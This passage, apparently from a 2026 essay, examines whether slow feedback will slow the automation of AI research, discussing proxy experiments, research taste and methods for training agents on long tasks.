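Developers can also keep the real datasets and buy more chips. *AceGRPO* (2026) describes training on 134 real competitions, with 80 graphics chips used only to run the agent's code. Each update used 64 responses, eight for each of eight competitions, and training took 400 updates. If each response required an experiment on 1,000 chips, running all 64 at once would take 64,000 chips, more than twice as many as the frontier run in the table above. Companies can afford this kind of training for small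 experiments, but they can't train an agent on thousands of large ones.

### Using small experiments to predict large ones

Human researchers can't afford thousands of large experiments either, so they use *proxy experiments*, which are small, cheap runs that they hope will predict the result of a large one.

Autoresearch shows that the lessons of a small training run can be specific to that run's length and hardware. adlrocha's *Auto-research* describes a ten-and-a-half-hour session in which the agent improved the model's prediction score by 2.82%. The largest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates. A smaller batch allows more updates in five minutes, which probably matters much less in a run that lasts months. The results also don't carry over to a different chip, because a faster chip processes more text in the same time.

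Small runs can also mislead by chance. According to vibecodehq, Karpathy's agent kept 15 of 83 changes in one set of runs. Some of those 15 may have improved the score only by luck.

Developers can limit both problems by testing in stages. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs, can test candidates on easy cases first and give only the promising ones harder tests. Researchers with 100 ideas could test each one with a thousandth of the compute of a full run, then the best ten with a fiftieth each, and then the best one at full size. This would take as much compute as 1.3 full runs, instead of 100. But an idea that fails the first stage never gets a larger test, so the method relies on the best ideas passing the small tests.

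Anthropic uses a small experiment for a different purpose, to measure how well its models do research work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, each new model gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to speed the program up as much as it can, without failing any of the tests that the original version passed. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

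This task is unusually easy to practise because the score is the running time, so each improvement also makes the next test quicker. An agent that thinks faster still has to wait for the current training run to finish, but one that thinks better may be able to write code that makes the next run shorter.

Anthropic warns that the figure of 52 depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a real-world training speedup. Developers have probably already removed most of the obvious waste from the code for a frontier run, so the figure doesn't mean that a nine-month run could finish in five days. The increase from 3 to 52 is still good evidence that the models became much better at this kind of work, since they all started from the same code.

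In another Anthropic project, a result from small models didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. AI agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computation.

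### How often small runs choose correctly

Roboticists can measure the sim-to-real gap by running the same controller in simulation and on a real robot. To measure the equivalent gap between small proxy experiments and large runs, researchers have to train large models with the options that the small runs rejected. Companies rarely do this because they use proxies to avoid that expense.

Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, up to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets. They then checked how often the results from smaller models predicted which of two datasets was better for the largest model. Results from models with 150 million parameters were correct for about 80% of the 300 pairs of datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. Each of these smaller models cost about 2% as much to train as a billion-parameter model.

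Better measurements made even smaller models useful for comparing datasets. A very small model gets almost every programming problem wrong, so counting its correct answers is little help in choosing between datasets. The probability it gives to a correct answer can still show which dataset brought the model closer to solving the problem. With this measure, results from small models predicted more than 80% of the comparisons on five benchmarks, including two programming benchmarks, with 0.01% of the computation. Two mathematics benchmarks remained almost unpredictable.

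A proxy that uses a thousandth of the compute of a full run and is right 80% of the time is therefore realistic, at least for choosing data. Suppose a company has 100 ideas for improving its training, each of which would make training either 1% more or 1% less efficient. The company knows how its current method performs at full size, so testing one idea takes one full run. It can test all 100 by proxy with a tenth of the compute of that run.

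If half of the ideas are good, the proxy accepts 40 good ones and 10 bad ones. If their effects multiply, these 50 ideas together improve efficiency by about 35%. A full run tests only one idea, so it can improve efficiency by at most 1%.

If only ten of the ideas are good, eight of them pass the proxy test, along with 18 of the 90 bad ones, and efficiency falls by about 10%. Even a fairly accurate test does harm when most of the ideas are bad and the company adopts everything that passes.

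Repeating the test helps if the errors are due to chance. If the company runs each proxy nine times and goes with the majority result, it will be right 98% of the time. It then accepts about ten good ideas and two bad ones, for a gain of about 8%, at slightly less than the cost of one full run. But if the proxy is wrong because small models respond differently from large ones, repeating it won't correct the error.

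The difference between random and consistent errors also matters when developers use a proxy to reward an agent. Random errors in 20% of the scores reduce the average difference between good and bad choices to 60% of its true size, so training needs about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many scores. If each proxy score costs a thousandth as much as a full run, training with the proxy is still about 360 times cheaper. If the errors are consistent, more scores only make the agent better at choosing what works in small models, much as a robot can learn a movement that works only in the simulator.

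Magnusson and colleagues found signs of both kinds of error. Repeated runs with the same data could differ by a couple of percentage points. They also often saw one dataset overtake another as models grew, though they had trouble telling these crossovers from chance. In principle, researchers can predict crossovers by training models of several sizes and extending the trend, but none of the eight methods Magnusson's team tried for this beat ranking the datasets with one small model for the same amount of computation.

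### Improvements that small runs miss

Some consistent errors come from how researchers run small experiments. They usually train every small model with the same settings to make the comparison fair, but a company doing a large run adjusts the settings to suit its data. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a dataset, one with more of the repeated text removed. Slightly raising the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, changed which version looked better.

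They found a simple remedy, training the small models with a much lower learning rate than usual. At such a low rate, the ranking depends mostly on how closely the training data resembles the test data, and much less on whether the settings suit one dataset. With this change, models of 125 million parameters ranked 23 datasets in nearly the same order as carefully tuned models of 1 billion, with a rank correlation above 0.95. OpenAI's roboticists similarly narrowed the sim-to-real gap by changing how they trained in simulation. But a billion parameters is still small, so neither study of datasets shows how well proxies predict a frontier run.

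Small experiments can't reveal an improvement that hardly exists at small scale, even with better settings. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations on small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that the gains came to less than 10 times.

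Much of the difference seems to come from the Transformer, the design behind current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a fairly low level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extend this trend to the computation used for large models in 2023 and estimate an advantage for the Transformer of about 350 times. This is a very long extrapolation, because their largest model had only 29 million parameters. They also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

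Researchers running a small experiment would still have picked the Transformer, but they would have seen a good, ordinary improvement instead of a historic one. Most of the other changes Gundlach and colleagues tested gave about the same gain at every size, so a small run would have measured them fairly. Small experiments may therefore work well as proxies for routine improvements but badly for the rare ones that matter most. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse in small models and better in large ones, in which case researchers would reject them after a small test.

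Researchers have already made one expensive mistake partly because they relied on small experiments. In 2020, a team at OpenAI used fairly small training runs to work out how to divide extra computation between a larger model and more training text. Their formula put too much into the size of the model. Within the range they had tested, it performed about as well as the formula that replaced it in 2022, but the gap in performance grew with model size. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 the newer formula would have made training 3.7 times as efficient as the old one, though they don't know how many developers had followed the old formula.

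*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a formula to illustrate an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the amount of training computation. If T is 10, raising A from 10 to 100 leaves capability at 100. If T is 100, the same improvement raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Researchers who tested the better algorithms only at T = 10 would conclude that they were useless.

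According to the paper, past algorithmic progress mostly helped large models, but this may be partly because companies were looking for ways to use rapidly growing amounts of computation. With fewer chips, they might have found more ideas that work at small scale. If so, small experiments could be more useful in future than this history suggests. But a company looking for the next Transformer will also have to try some ideas in larger runs after they did poorly in small ones, and it can't tell from the small runs which ideas to choose.

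## Research judgment

Suppose an AI company can afford one large experiment this quarter, and its researchers are considering three: a new source of training text, a replacement for part of the Transformer, and a different way of rewarding agents. The training text did best in small runs. But small runs can underestimate the benefit of a design change, so somebody has to choose without conclusive results.

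*Research judgment*, which researchers often call taste, is skill at choosing which questions, experiments and results deserve further work. Carrying out the chosen experiment is a separate skill. For example, an engineer might flawlessly train two models to compare two datasets when nobody needs the comparison.

### Why choices are hard to learn from

The company will have a result in a few months, but it may take years to learn whether the direction was good, because an idea that fails at first can succeed later with more data or a small correction. The company won't find out what the other two experiments would have shown. It also can't repeat the choice next quarter under the same conditions, since its models, chips and competitors' results will all have changed. Patel notes that learning in situations that keep changing and can't be reset is a known open problem in reinforcement learning.

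Asking experts is faster, but they often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Because the conference rejects most papers, this means a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. These reviewers could read the finished results, which don't yet exist when someone is choosing a research direction.

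People develop research judgment despite slow feedback. A researcher who starts a project every six months starts 60 in 30 years. If they learned only whether each project succeeded, they would get at most 60 bits of information in a career. Most of their judgment must therefore come from other sources, presumably reading about other people's projects, hearing objections from colleagues and watching experiments go wrong. Language models have read far more papers than any person, so the shortage of outcomes doesn't by itself mean that they can't learn judgment.

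### Agents with an open question

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on the research questions of two papers that weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about controlling the personality traits of language models, and the other was about detecting when a prediction model's input data has changed too much for its predictions to be reliable. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own running costs, and a separate budget for graphics chips. The original authors then graded its papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

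The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed earlier work, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The agents then gave up on those hypotheses too easily. On the second question, the agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, mostly using artificially altered data. With about 110 hours left, it tried no new approaches and instead argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap". On the first question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

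Slow feedback doesn't fully explain these failures. The agents could ask a separate copy of the model to review their drafts, and it raised many of the same objections as the authors and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they stopped with more than half of their operating budget unspent. One possible explanation is that they had rarely practised abandoning days of work, since most practice tasks are much shorter. The reviews weren't necessarily good feedback either, because both papers were bad and the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

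Two papers are a small sample. The authors knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the team, as they disclose, are also known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon get out of control. But when they repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made most of the same mistakes, except that it used its whole budget in just over two days.

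AI companies seem to leave these decisions to people as well. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the research priorities. People had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. The technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's chart of results on real research tasks as flat. According to *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), METR looked at how four leading AI companies used agents in early 2026 and saw no sign that any of them let agents decide what to research or how to spend the budget.

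Kanke tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on much smaller choices. Each agent read a recent paper about language models, proposed five experiments and ranked them. A separate agent then had up to 45 minutes on one graphics chip to carry out each experiment, including those ranked last, to find out what the less favoured options would have shown. Three AI models judged the results.

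The experiment an agent ranked first was also the judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment an agent wrote down first was their favourite about as often, so the ranking added little. The agents tended to start with the obvious ideas. Of the 415 experiments, the AI judges rated 194 as sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. No people took the same test, so the results don't show whether researchers would have ranked the experiments better. The agents also knew that every experiment would run, which gave them little reason to rank carefully.

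### Ideas that look better than they are

A faster way to get feedback is to have experts rate proposals before anyone carries them out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well such ratings match ratings of the finished work. They randomly assigned 43 researchers either an idea from a human expert or one from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea and writing a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

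| Average score, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas as proposals but lower as finished projects. Their scores fell significantly more on all four measures, though the final difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

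Expert ratings of ideas before and after execution were only weakly related in most cases. The AI ideas rated more exciting before execution tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. An agent trained on expert ratings of proposals might therefore learn to write ideas that sound exciting but disappoint when tried.

Training on finished projects would avoid this but cost far more. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, the researcher and reviewers for one idea cost nearly $2,900 before computing costs, so a group of 64 would cost about $184,000. The researchers had up to three months to finish.

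### Research with a built-in score

Agents do much better when a research question comes with a reliable measure of success. For example, the Anthropic agents closed 97% of the gap between a weak supervisor and correct answers. Kirgis and colleagues class that project with tasks that a program can score, because the result was the performance of the trained model. People had chosen the question and the measure. The agents had to decide what to try next, but they could see from each experiment whether they had made progress.

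Mathematicians can write a proof in the language of Lean, a *proof assistant* that checks whether every step follows from the ones before. A proof with a gap fails, however persuasive it sounds, and nobody has to wait years or ask a committee to find out. Developers can therefore run thousands of attempts at the same theorem and reward the ones that pass.

Training on proofs checked by Lean also teaches an agent some judgment. To prove a difficult theorem, the agent has to choose which smaller results to prove first, and it learns that a choice was useful when the full proof succeeds. But Lean accepts any valid proof, including a proof that 1,234 + 1 = 1,235. It doesn't check whether a theorem is worth proving, or whether the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant.

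Most machine learning research is less convenient because researchers have to choose both the question and how to measure the answer. Several teams have tried to train models to make these choices by using a substitute for an idea's eventual value.

### Predicting which idea works

Published papers contain thousands of comparisons between methods, and each one can serve as a practice question. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to read descriptions of two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety rules, and predict which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They trained it on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others. Each test pair included at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff.

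Training raised the model's accuracy from about 51%, no better than guessing, to 77%. On 45 harder pairs about language models, a version that could also search older papers was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for majority votes by groups of five experts, a difference of only seven pairs. On unpublished ideas, which the model can't have encountered before, it was right on 21 of 33. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

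The reward depends on a measured result, so the model can't do well just by agreeing with popular opinion. Wen and colleagues also checked whether it favored fashionable ideas. It was about as accurate when the older idea won as when the newer one did, and adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea didn't lead the model to choose it. But the training data leaves out most of the ideas that researchers chose not to test or publish. The model also learns only which method scores higher on a benchmark, not whether the benchmark is useful.

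Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experiments that nobody had selected for publication. The experiments were on training and running language models, and took an average of 65 hours of chip time each. Claude Opus 5 read descriptions of proposed changes and predicted how much each would help. Its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with the real results, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. The correlation rose to 0.77 after the model read the records of earlier experiments in the same setting. In a separate test, records from other settings raised it from 0.63 to 0.73.

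The records helped much more than extra reasoning. In one setting, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum improved the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records at low effort improved it to 0.89. When the model had to pick three of 16 possible experiments, the gain it missed by overlooking the best one was 58% smaller on average with the records.

This is encouraging for training with slow feedback, because an experiment has to run only once and its result can then inform hundreds of later choices. A large AI company has probably kept records of many thousands of experiments, so it could benefit a lot. But Wang and colleagues worked mostly with models of 100 to 200 million parameters, so their results share the weakness of other proxy experiments. The goal of each experiment was also fixed in advance, and the model judged only how to reach it.

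### Learning from citations

Citations are an obvious measure of whether other researchers found a paper useful. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to read the titles and abstracts of two papers and predict which had more citations. The training data was about 720,000 pairs, with both papers in each pair from the same field and year. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above that of the much larger GPT-5.4 Thinking. The trained model was right 83.1% of the time on papers from 2025, which were published after the training data ended.

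The team then used a smaller version of this judge to train a second model to propose ideas. Given a paper, the second model wrote several follow-up ideas, the judge compared them in pairs, and each idea's reward was its share of wins. After training, three other AI models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. Most of this improvement didn't depend on citations, since the figure was still 73% when the team used a judge that had never trained on them.

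No one carried out any of the ideas, so they could have the same weakness as the proposals in the study by Si and colleagues. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this.

Citation counts also depend more directly on fashion than experimental results do. In one example, the judge correctly picks a paper on training algorithms over one on artificial data, partly because it expects the topic to stay relevant for longer. This is a sensible way to predict what other researchers will read, but it is little evidence of whether the method works. Fashionable topics can't fully explain the trained judge's improvement, which was still 8 to 12 percentage points on pairs matched by topic or by author. The judge may have learned to recognise useful work within a topic, or just work that other researchers like to cite.

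Citations can be a poor measure of a paper's value. OpenAI's 2020 formula, which put too much computation into model size, was widely cited. A judge trained on citations would correctly predict the paper's influence, but a company that followed the formula would have wasted a lot of computation. Tong and colleagues also point out that some papers get few citations at first and become important later. The newest papers in their test can have had only a year or two to collect citations.

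*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) proposes a similar signal for fields without a clear score: the record of which papers were published and how prestigious the journals were. Leading models that hadn't been trained on this record predicted these outcomes at close to chance. But the two NeurIPS committees often disagreed, so a model that predicted such decisions perfectly would also have learned the reviewers' habits and the luck involved.

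### Replaying old decisions

Developers could also give a model everything researchers knew on some past date, hide what happened next, and ask it what to work on. They could then compare its choice with what researchers did and how that turned out. Because the outcome is already known, developers can score a decision in minutes even if its results took three years to appear.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, did this for whole research communities. Agents using six models read papers from before 2026 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI. The team measured how closely these proposals matched the papers researchers published in 2026. As a benchmark, they measured how closely the 2026 papers matched one another. The proposals reached only 18% of that benchmark. The agents often chose the same problems as the researchers, but rarely the same way of solving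 them.

A match shows only that an agent agreed with the community, and a proposal without one might be an opportunity that everybody missed. To test this, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 experienced reviewers to rate 192 papers and proposals without telling them which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100 for expected success, the reviewers gave an average of 47 to proposals without a match, 54 to proposals with one and about 70 to the human papers. The team concludes that the unmatched ideas were mostly weaker. However, the reviewers come from the same community and may share its preferences. They also recognised 86% of the proposals as AI-written, and nobody carried the proposals out.

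Another of their results shows that agreement with human ideas would be a poor reward. Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but reviewers rated its proposals lowest by far. Rewarding agents for matching the 2026 papers would therefore have favoured Llama 4 Scout.

Replays also fail if the model's training data included what happened, and instructing the model to ignore it doesn't work. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a study of financial forecasting, told GPT-5 to answer as if the date were earlier. The share of facts GPT-5 claimed to know fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) avoids this problem in part of its experiment by using an ordinary program, with no information about later events, to find old astronomy papers that make conflicting claims about the same object. The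 study reports that these conflicts gave some indication of which questions would matter later.

For a language model, the safe solution is to use only decisions made after its training data ended. But as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out, companies now release models soon after their training data ends and replace them quickly, which leaves only short-term predictions to test. This is a serious problem for research judgment, because replaying a choice whose value took five years to become clear requires a model whose knowledge ends at least five years ago. Models that old are far weaker than current ones.

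Even a perfect replay can score only the choices that people made. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) gave eight models a research project and several possible next directions, and the models often showed a consistent preference for one that the original authors hadn't recommended. The authors may have been wrong, but if nobody followed the model's suggestion, there is no result to score it by. Somebody could test the suggestion by carrying it out, as Kanke did with experiments that took less than an hour, but for a year-long project that would take another year.

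## Breaking long tasks into short ones

A company that wants agents to carry out year-long projects can't wait a year for each training score, so it would rather train them on short tasks and hope that the skill carries over. The first premise in the argument for a slowdown is that a model has to train on long episodes to become good at long tasks.

### Small errors over many steps

The simplest reason to doubt the premise is arithmetic. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes are independent of one another, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ, so the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

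n = ln s / ln p

| Success per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

An agent that makes errors a tenth as often at each step can complete tasks about ten times as long. If real work followed this rule, an agent could prepare for a month-long project by practising single steps that take seconds to score.

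Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can hide progress. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point to the score on a short test, but it lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long.

They then tested whether models last as many turns without a mistake as the formula predicts, using a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model got a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn it received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, got the first turn right almost every time. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, a model would have an even chance of lasting 69 turns without a mistake, but the best model's chance fell below 50% within 15 turns.

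The growing length of the conversation was part of the cause, but models also made more mistakes when the conversation contained their earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues showed this by rewriting the earlier answers in the conversation. The more wrong answers they inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models handled long conversations better, but not their own errors. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

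Reasoning also helped when models had to add many numbers in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could add only a handful, while R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Sinha and colleagues designed the task themselves, so the models had presumably never practised it and must have benefited from training on other problems. But the models had exact instructions for every step, and the researchers say that doing well on the task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

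### Steps that are neither independent nor equal

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord found that a version of the formula fits METR's results well. In this version, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need to do the task. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

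Ord later changed his mind because of a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, and concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the chance of failure probably falls as the task continues. Agents therefore do better than his first model predicted on tasks longer than their 50% time horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

One possible reason is that some tasks have much harder steps than others. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right in half of its tasks and only 95% in the other half. It completes about 46% of 100-step tasks. Given that figure, the formula would predict 2% for 500-step tasks, but the agent completes about 30% because it still succeeds at most of the easy ones. Developers then gain most by finding the kinds of step the agent can't do, which it can often practise separately.

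Steps can also be harder in a chain than on their own. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained school mathematics problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. In one chain, a babysitter's pay becomes the price of a wallet, and the amount still needed to buy the wallet becomes the length of a letter. A model with 3 billion parameters solved 82.8% of single problems. If it had kept that success rate at each step, it would have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains and 56.7% of three-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1% and 20.1%. The team thinks that chains need extra skills, such as keeping track of earlier results. Some of the numbers carried over may also have been more awkward than the original ones.

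### From short practice to longer tasks

Motwani and colleagues then trained copies of the model with different methods, using the same amount of computation for each. They scored only the final answer of each chain.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 4 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
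| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Lengthening chains, up to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Training on single problems hardly helped the model solve chains of problems. Training only on the longest chains didn't help with those chains, because the model almost never solved one and so had little to learn from. Mixing all the lengths from the start made the model worse at chains than it had been before training. It improved clearly only when the chains grew longer in stages.

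These results support part of the first premise. Patel took Dario Amodei's remark about context length as a hint that training on short tasks doesn't carry over to long ones, and in this experiment training on the shortest tasks didn't. But the agent didn't need to train at the full length. A copy trained on chains of up to four problems solved 9.2% of five-problem chains, nearly as many as the copy that had trained on them.

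The training also improved performance on some other tasks. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, the fully trained model scored 10.5%, compared with 5.1% before training and 6.9% after ordinary training on single problems. It got slightly worse at geometry puzzles. Motwani and colleagues also found that they could replace some of the longer chains with shorter ones and reach about the same accuracy if they used more computation for training, which is useful for developers who have few long tasks.

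How much time short training tasks save depends on how far the skill carries over to longer ones. An agent that can work for twice as long as anything it has practised needs 15-day episodes to prepare for a 30-day task, which saves little time, but one that can work ten times as long needs only three-day episodes. The trained model solved only 2.2% of eight-problem chains, up from zero, so the skill didn't carry over far in this experiment. The model was small and the problems were artificial, though, and larger models may do better.

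In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) lengthened episodes in stages on much more realistic tasks. Their agent reads a machine learning paper and writes code to reproduce its results, and an AI model scores the code against a detailed list of requirements. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, which the researchers considered too long for ordinary reinforcement learning.

The team first trained their model to imitate thousands of successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, each too long for the model to read at once. They cut each record into overlapping pieces and put the task and the paper at the start of every piece. After this training, the model worked for an average of 8.9 hours per task instead of 1.5. Its score on PaperBench, a benchmark of 20 papers, rose from 38.6 to 55.9.

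Reinforcement learning followed in three stages. In the first, the team stopped every attempt after two hours and scored whatever code existed. They extended the limit to four hours in the second stage and six in the third. The score rose to 57.3, then 58.7, then 62.6. The six-hour stage helped most, but it came after the earlier training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of longer episodes. About 70% of the total improvement came from imitating a stronger model that could already do the task, which isn't an option for the most capable models.

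The skill also carried over only weakly to other kinds of work. Reinforcement learning raised the number of bugs the model fixed on SWE-bench Verified from 304 to 314 out of 500. On a set of difficult command-line tasks, it raised the number solved from seven to eight out of 48. Both gains could be due to chance.

### Scores before the end

Developers can also keep the long task and score parts of it. For the clinic's booking app, they might give the agent one point when the database works, another when a patient can book an appointment, and a third when the clinic can cancel one. These process rewards arrive within hours. However, somebody has to choose the milestones in advance, and an agent that earns points only for visible features may neglect security. Milestones are most useful when nearly every good solution goes through the same stages, as in the Kaggle competitions, where a program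 must load the data before it can train a model.

A value function can provide feedback partway through a task without a list of stages. If its estimate of the chance of success rises from 40% to 60% after the agent simplifies the database, the algorithm can immediately credit that decision with 0.2. Using an estimate in place of a result that hasn't arrived yet is called *bootstrapping*.

The value function has to learn its estimates from finished attempts. One finished project provides thousands of half-finished states to learn from, so developers need fewer long episodes, but they still need some. If the estimates are wrong, the agent learns to pursue states that only look promising.

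In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that value functions didn't play a prominent role in current training, and that o1 and R1 had apparently learned without one. Comparing attempts within a group helps explain why, since it doesn't require developers to train a second network. But when each attempt takes two days, the comparison can't begin until those two days are over.

For this reason, Ross Taylor and Chengxi Taylor, who run the London reinforcement learning company General Reasoning, argue for bringing back value functions in *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026). They expect a value function, which they also call a *critic*, to reduce the noise from long attempts and let training continue before an attempt ends. They also expect it to suit agents that periodically summarise their work and carry on from the summary when their context fills up.

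They have some experience with the method. Ross Taylor's team at Meta used a critic to train Llama models on mathematics, and he reports strong results that the team never published. But they have no measured results to support their proposal to use critics on very long tasks. Liu and colleagues trained without a critic by comparing scores within a group of attempts, which lasted up to six hours each.

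### Learning from every token

Another method avoids waiting for a score by using a copy of the model with more information in its context as the teacher. Suppose an agent has worked at the clinic for a week. Its context includes the staff's complaints, its own failed attempts and the fact that patients must pay deposits. A fresh copy of the model has none of this in its context.

In *on-policy self-distillation*, the fresh copy attempts a task and the experienced copy reads the attempt. At each token, the algorithm compares the probabilities the two copies give to possible next tokens, then adjusts the fresh copy's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the experienced copy's. If the fresh copy starts designing the payment page without asking about deposits, the experienced copy would give a higher probability to asking. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore provides 1,000 corrections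 instead of one pass-or-fail result, and developers don't need a program to check the answer.

Patel describes how this might work by the end of 2027. An agent works alongside a user for a week, and the user then gives a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, the model transfers what it learned into its weights. He prefers this to training the model to predict the whole record of the week, because a person gets better at a job by remembering a few lessons rather than every word of every conversation.

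A weakness he points out is that after the fresh copy makes a mistake, everything it writes follows from that mistake, so the experienced copy is judging a path it would never have taken. One proposed remedy is for the experienced copy to rewrite the attempt from the mistake onwards.

Self-distillation gets more out of each long experience, but it doesn't make the experience shorter. It also can't pass on anything the experienced copy hasn't learned. After a week, that copy may have learned about deposits, but it can't yet have learned whether its code will be easy to change when the clinic opens a second branch.

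### Training while episodes are still running

If developers don't run attempts and model updates at the same time, the training chips sit idle until the slowest attempt ends. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem even though every attempt had the same time limit. All the attempts ended at once, which overloaded the judging model and left the machines that ran the agents idle. The team fixed this by starting the next attempts during the judging and carrying unfinished ones over to the next round.

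Overlapping leaves developers with attempts from older versions of the model. Taylor and Taylor say that, in their experience with their own setup, attempts up to eight updates old are normally still usable. Training may become unstable sooner in other setups.

With a limit of eight, developers can make eight updates in the time one episode takes, compared with one under the simplest schedule.

| Length of episode | Updates a year, waiting for each batch | Updates a year, overlapping | Time for 1,000 updates, overlapping |
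|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 365 | 2,920 | 4 months |
| 30 days | 12 | 97 | 10 years |

Overlapping makes one-day episodes practical for learning a skill that takes 1,000 updates. With thirty-day episodes, it cuts the learning time from 82 years to 10, which is still far too slow.

To go faster, developers have to train on parts of an episode. They can cut an attempt short and score what exists, as Liu and colleagues did, or use a value function to estimate how it would have ended. If the agent works in a sandbox, they can also save its state 40 hours into a two-day project and have many copies practise the last eight hours. Each copy gets a real final result after eight hours. This teaches the agent to finish a project well but not to start one, because the saved state already includes the important early decisions.

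### Learning during the task

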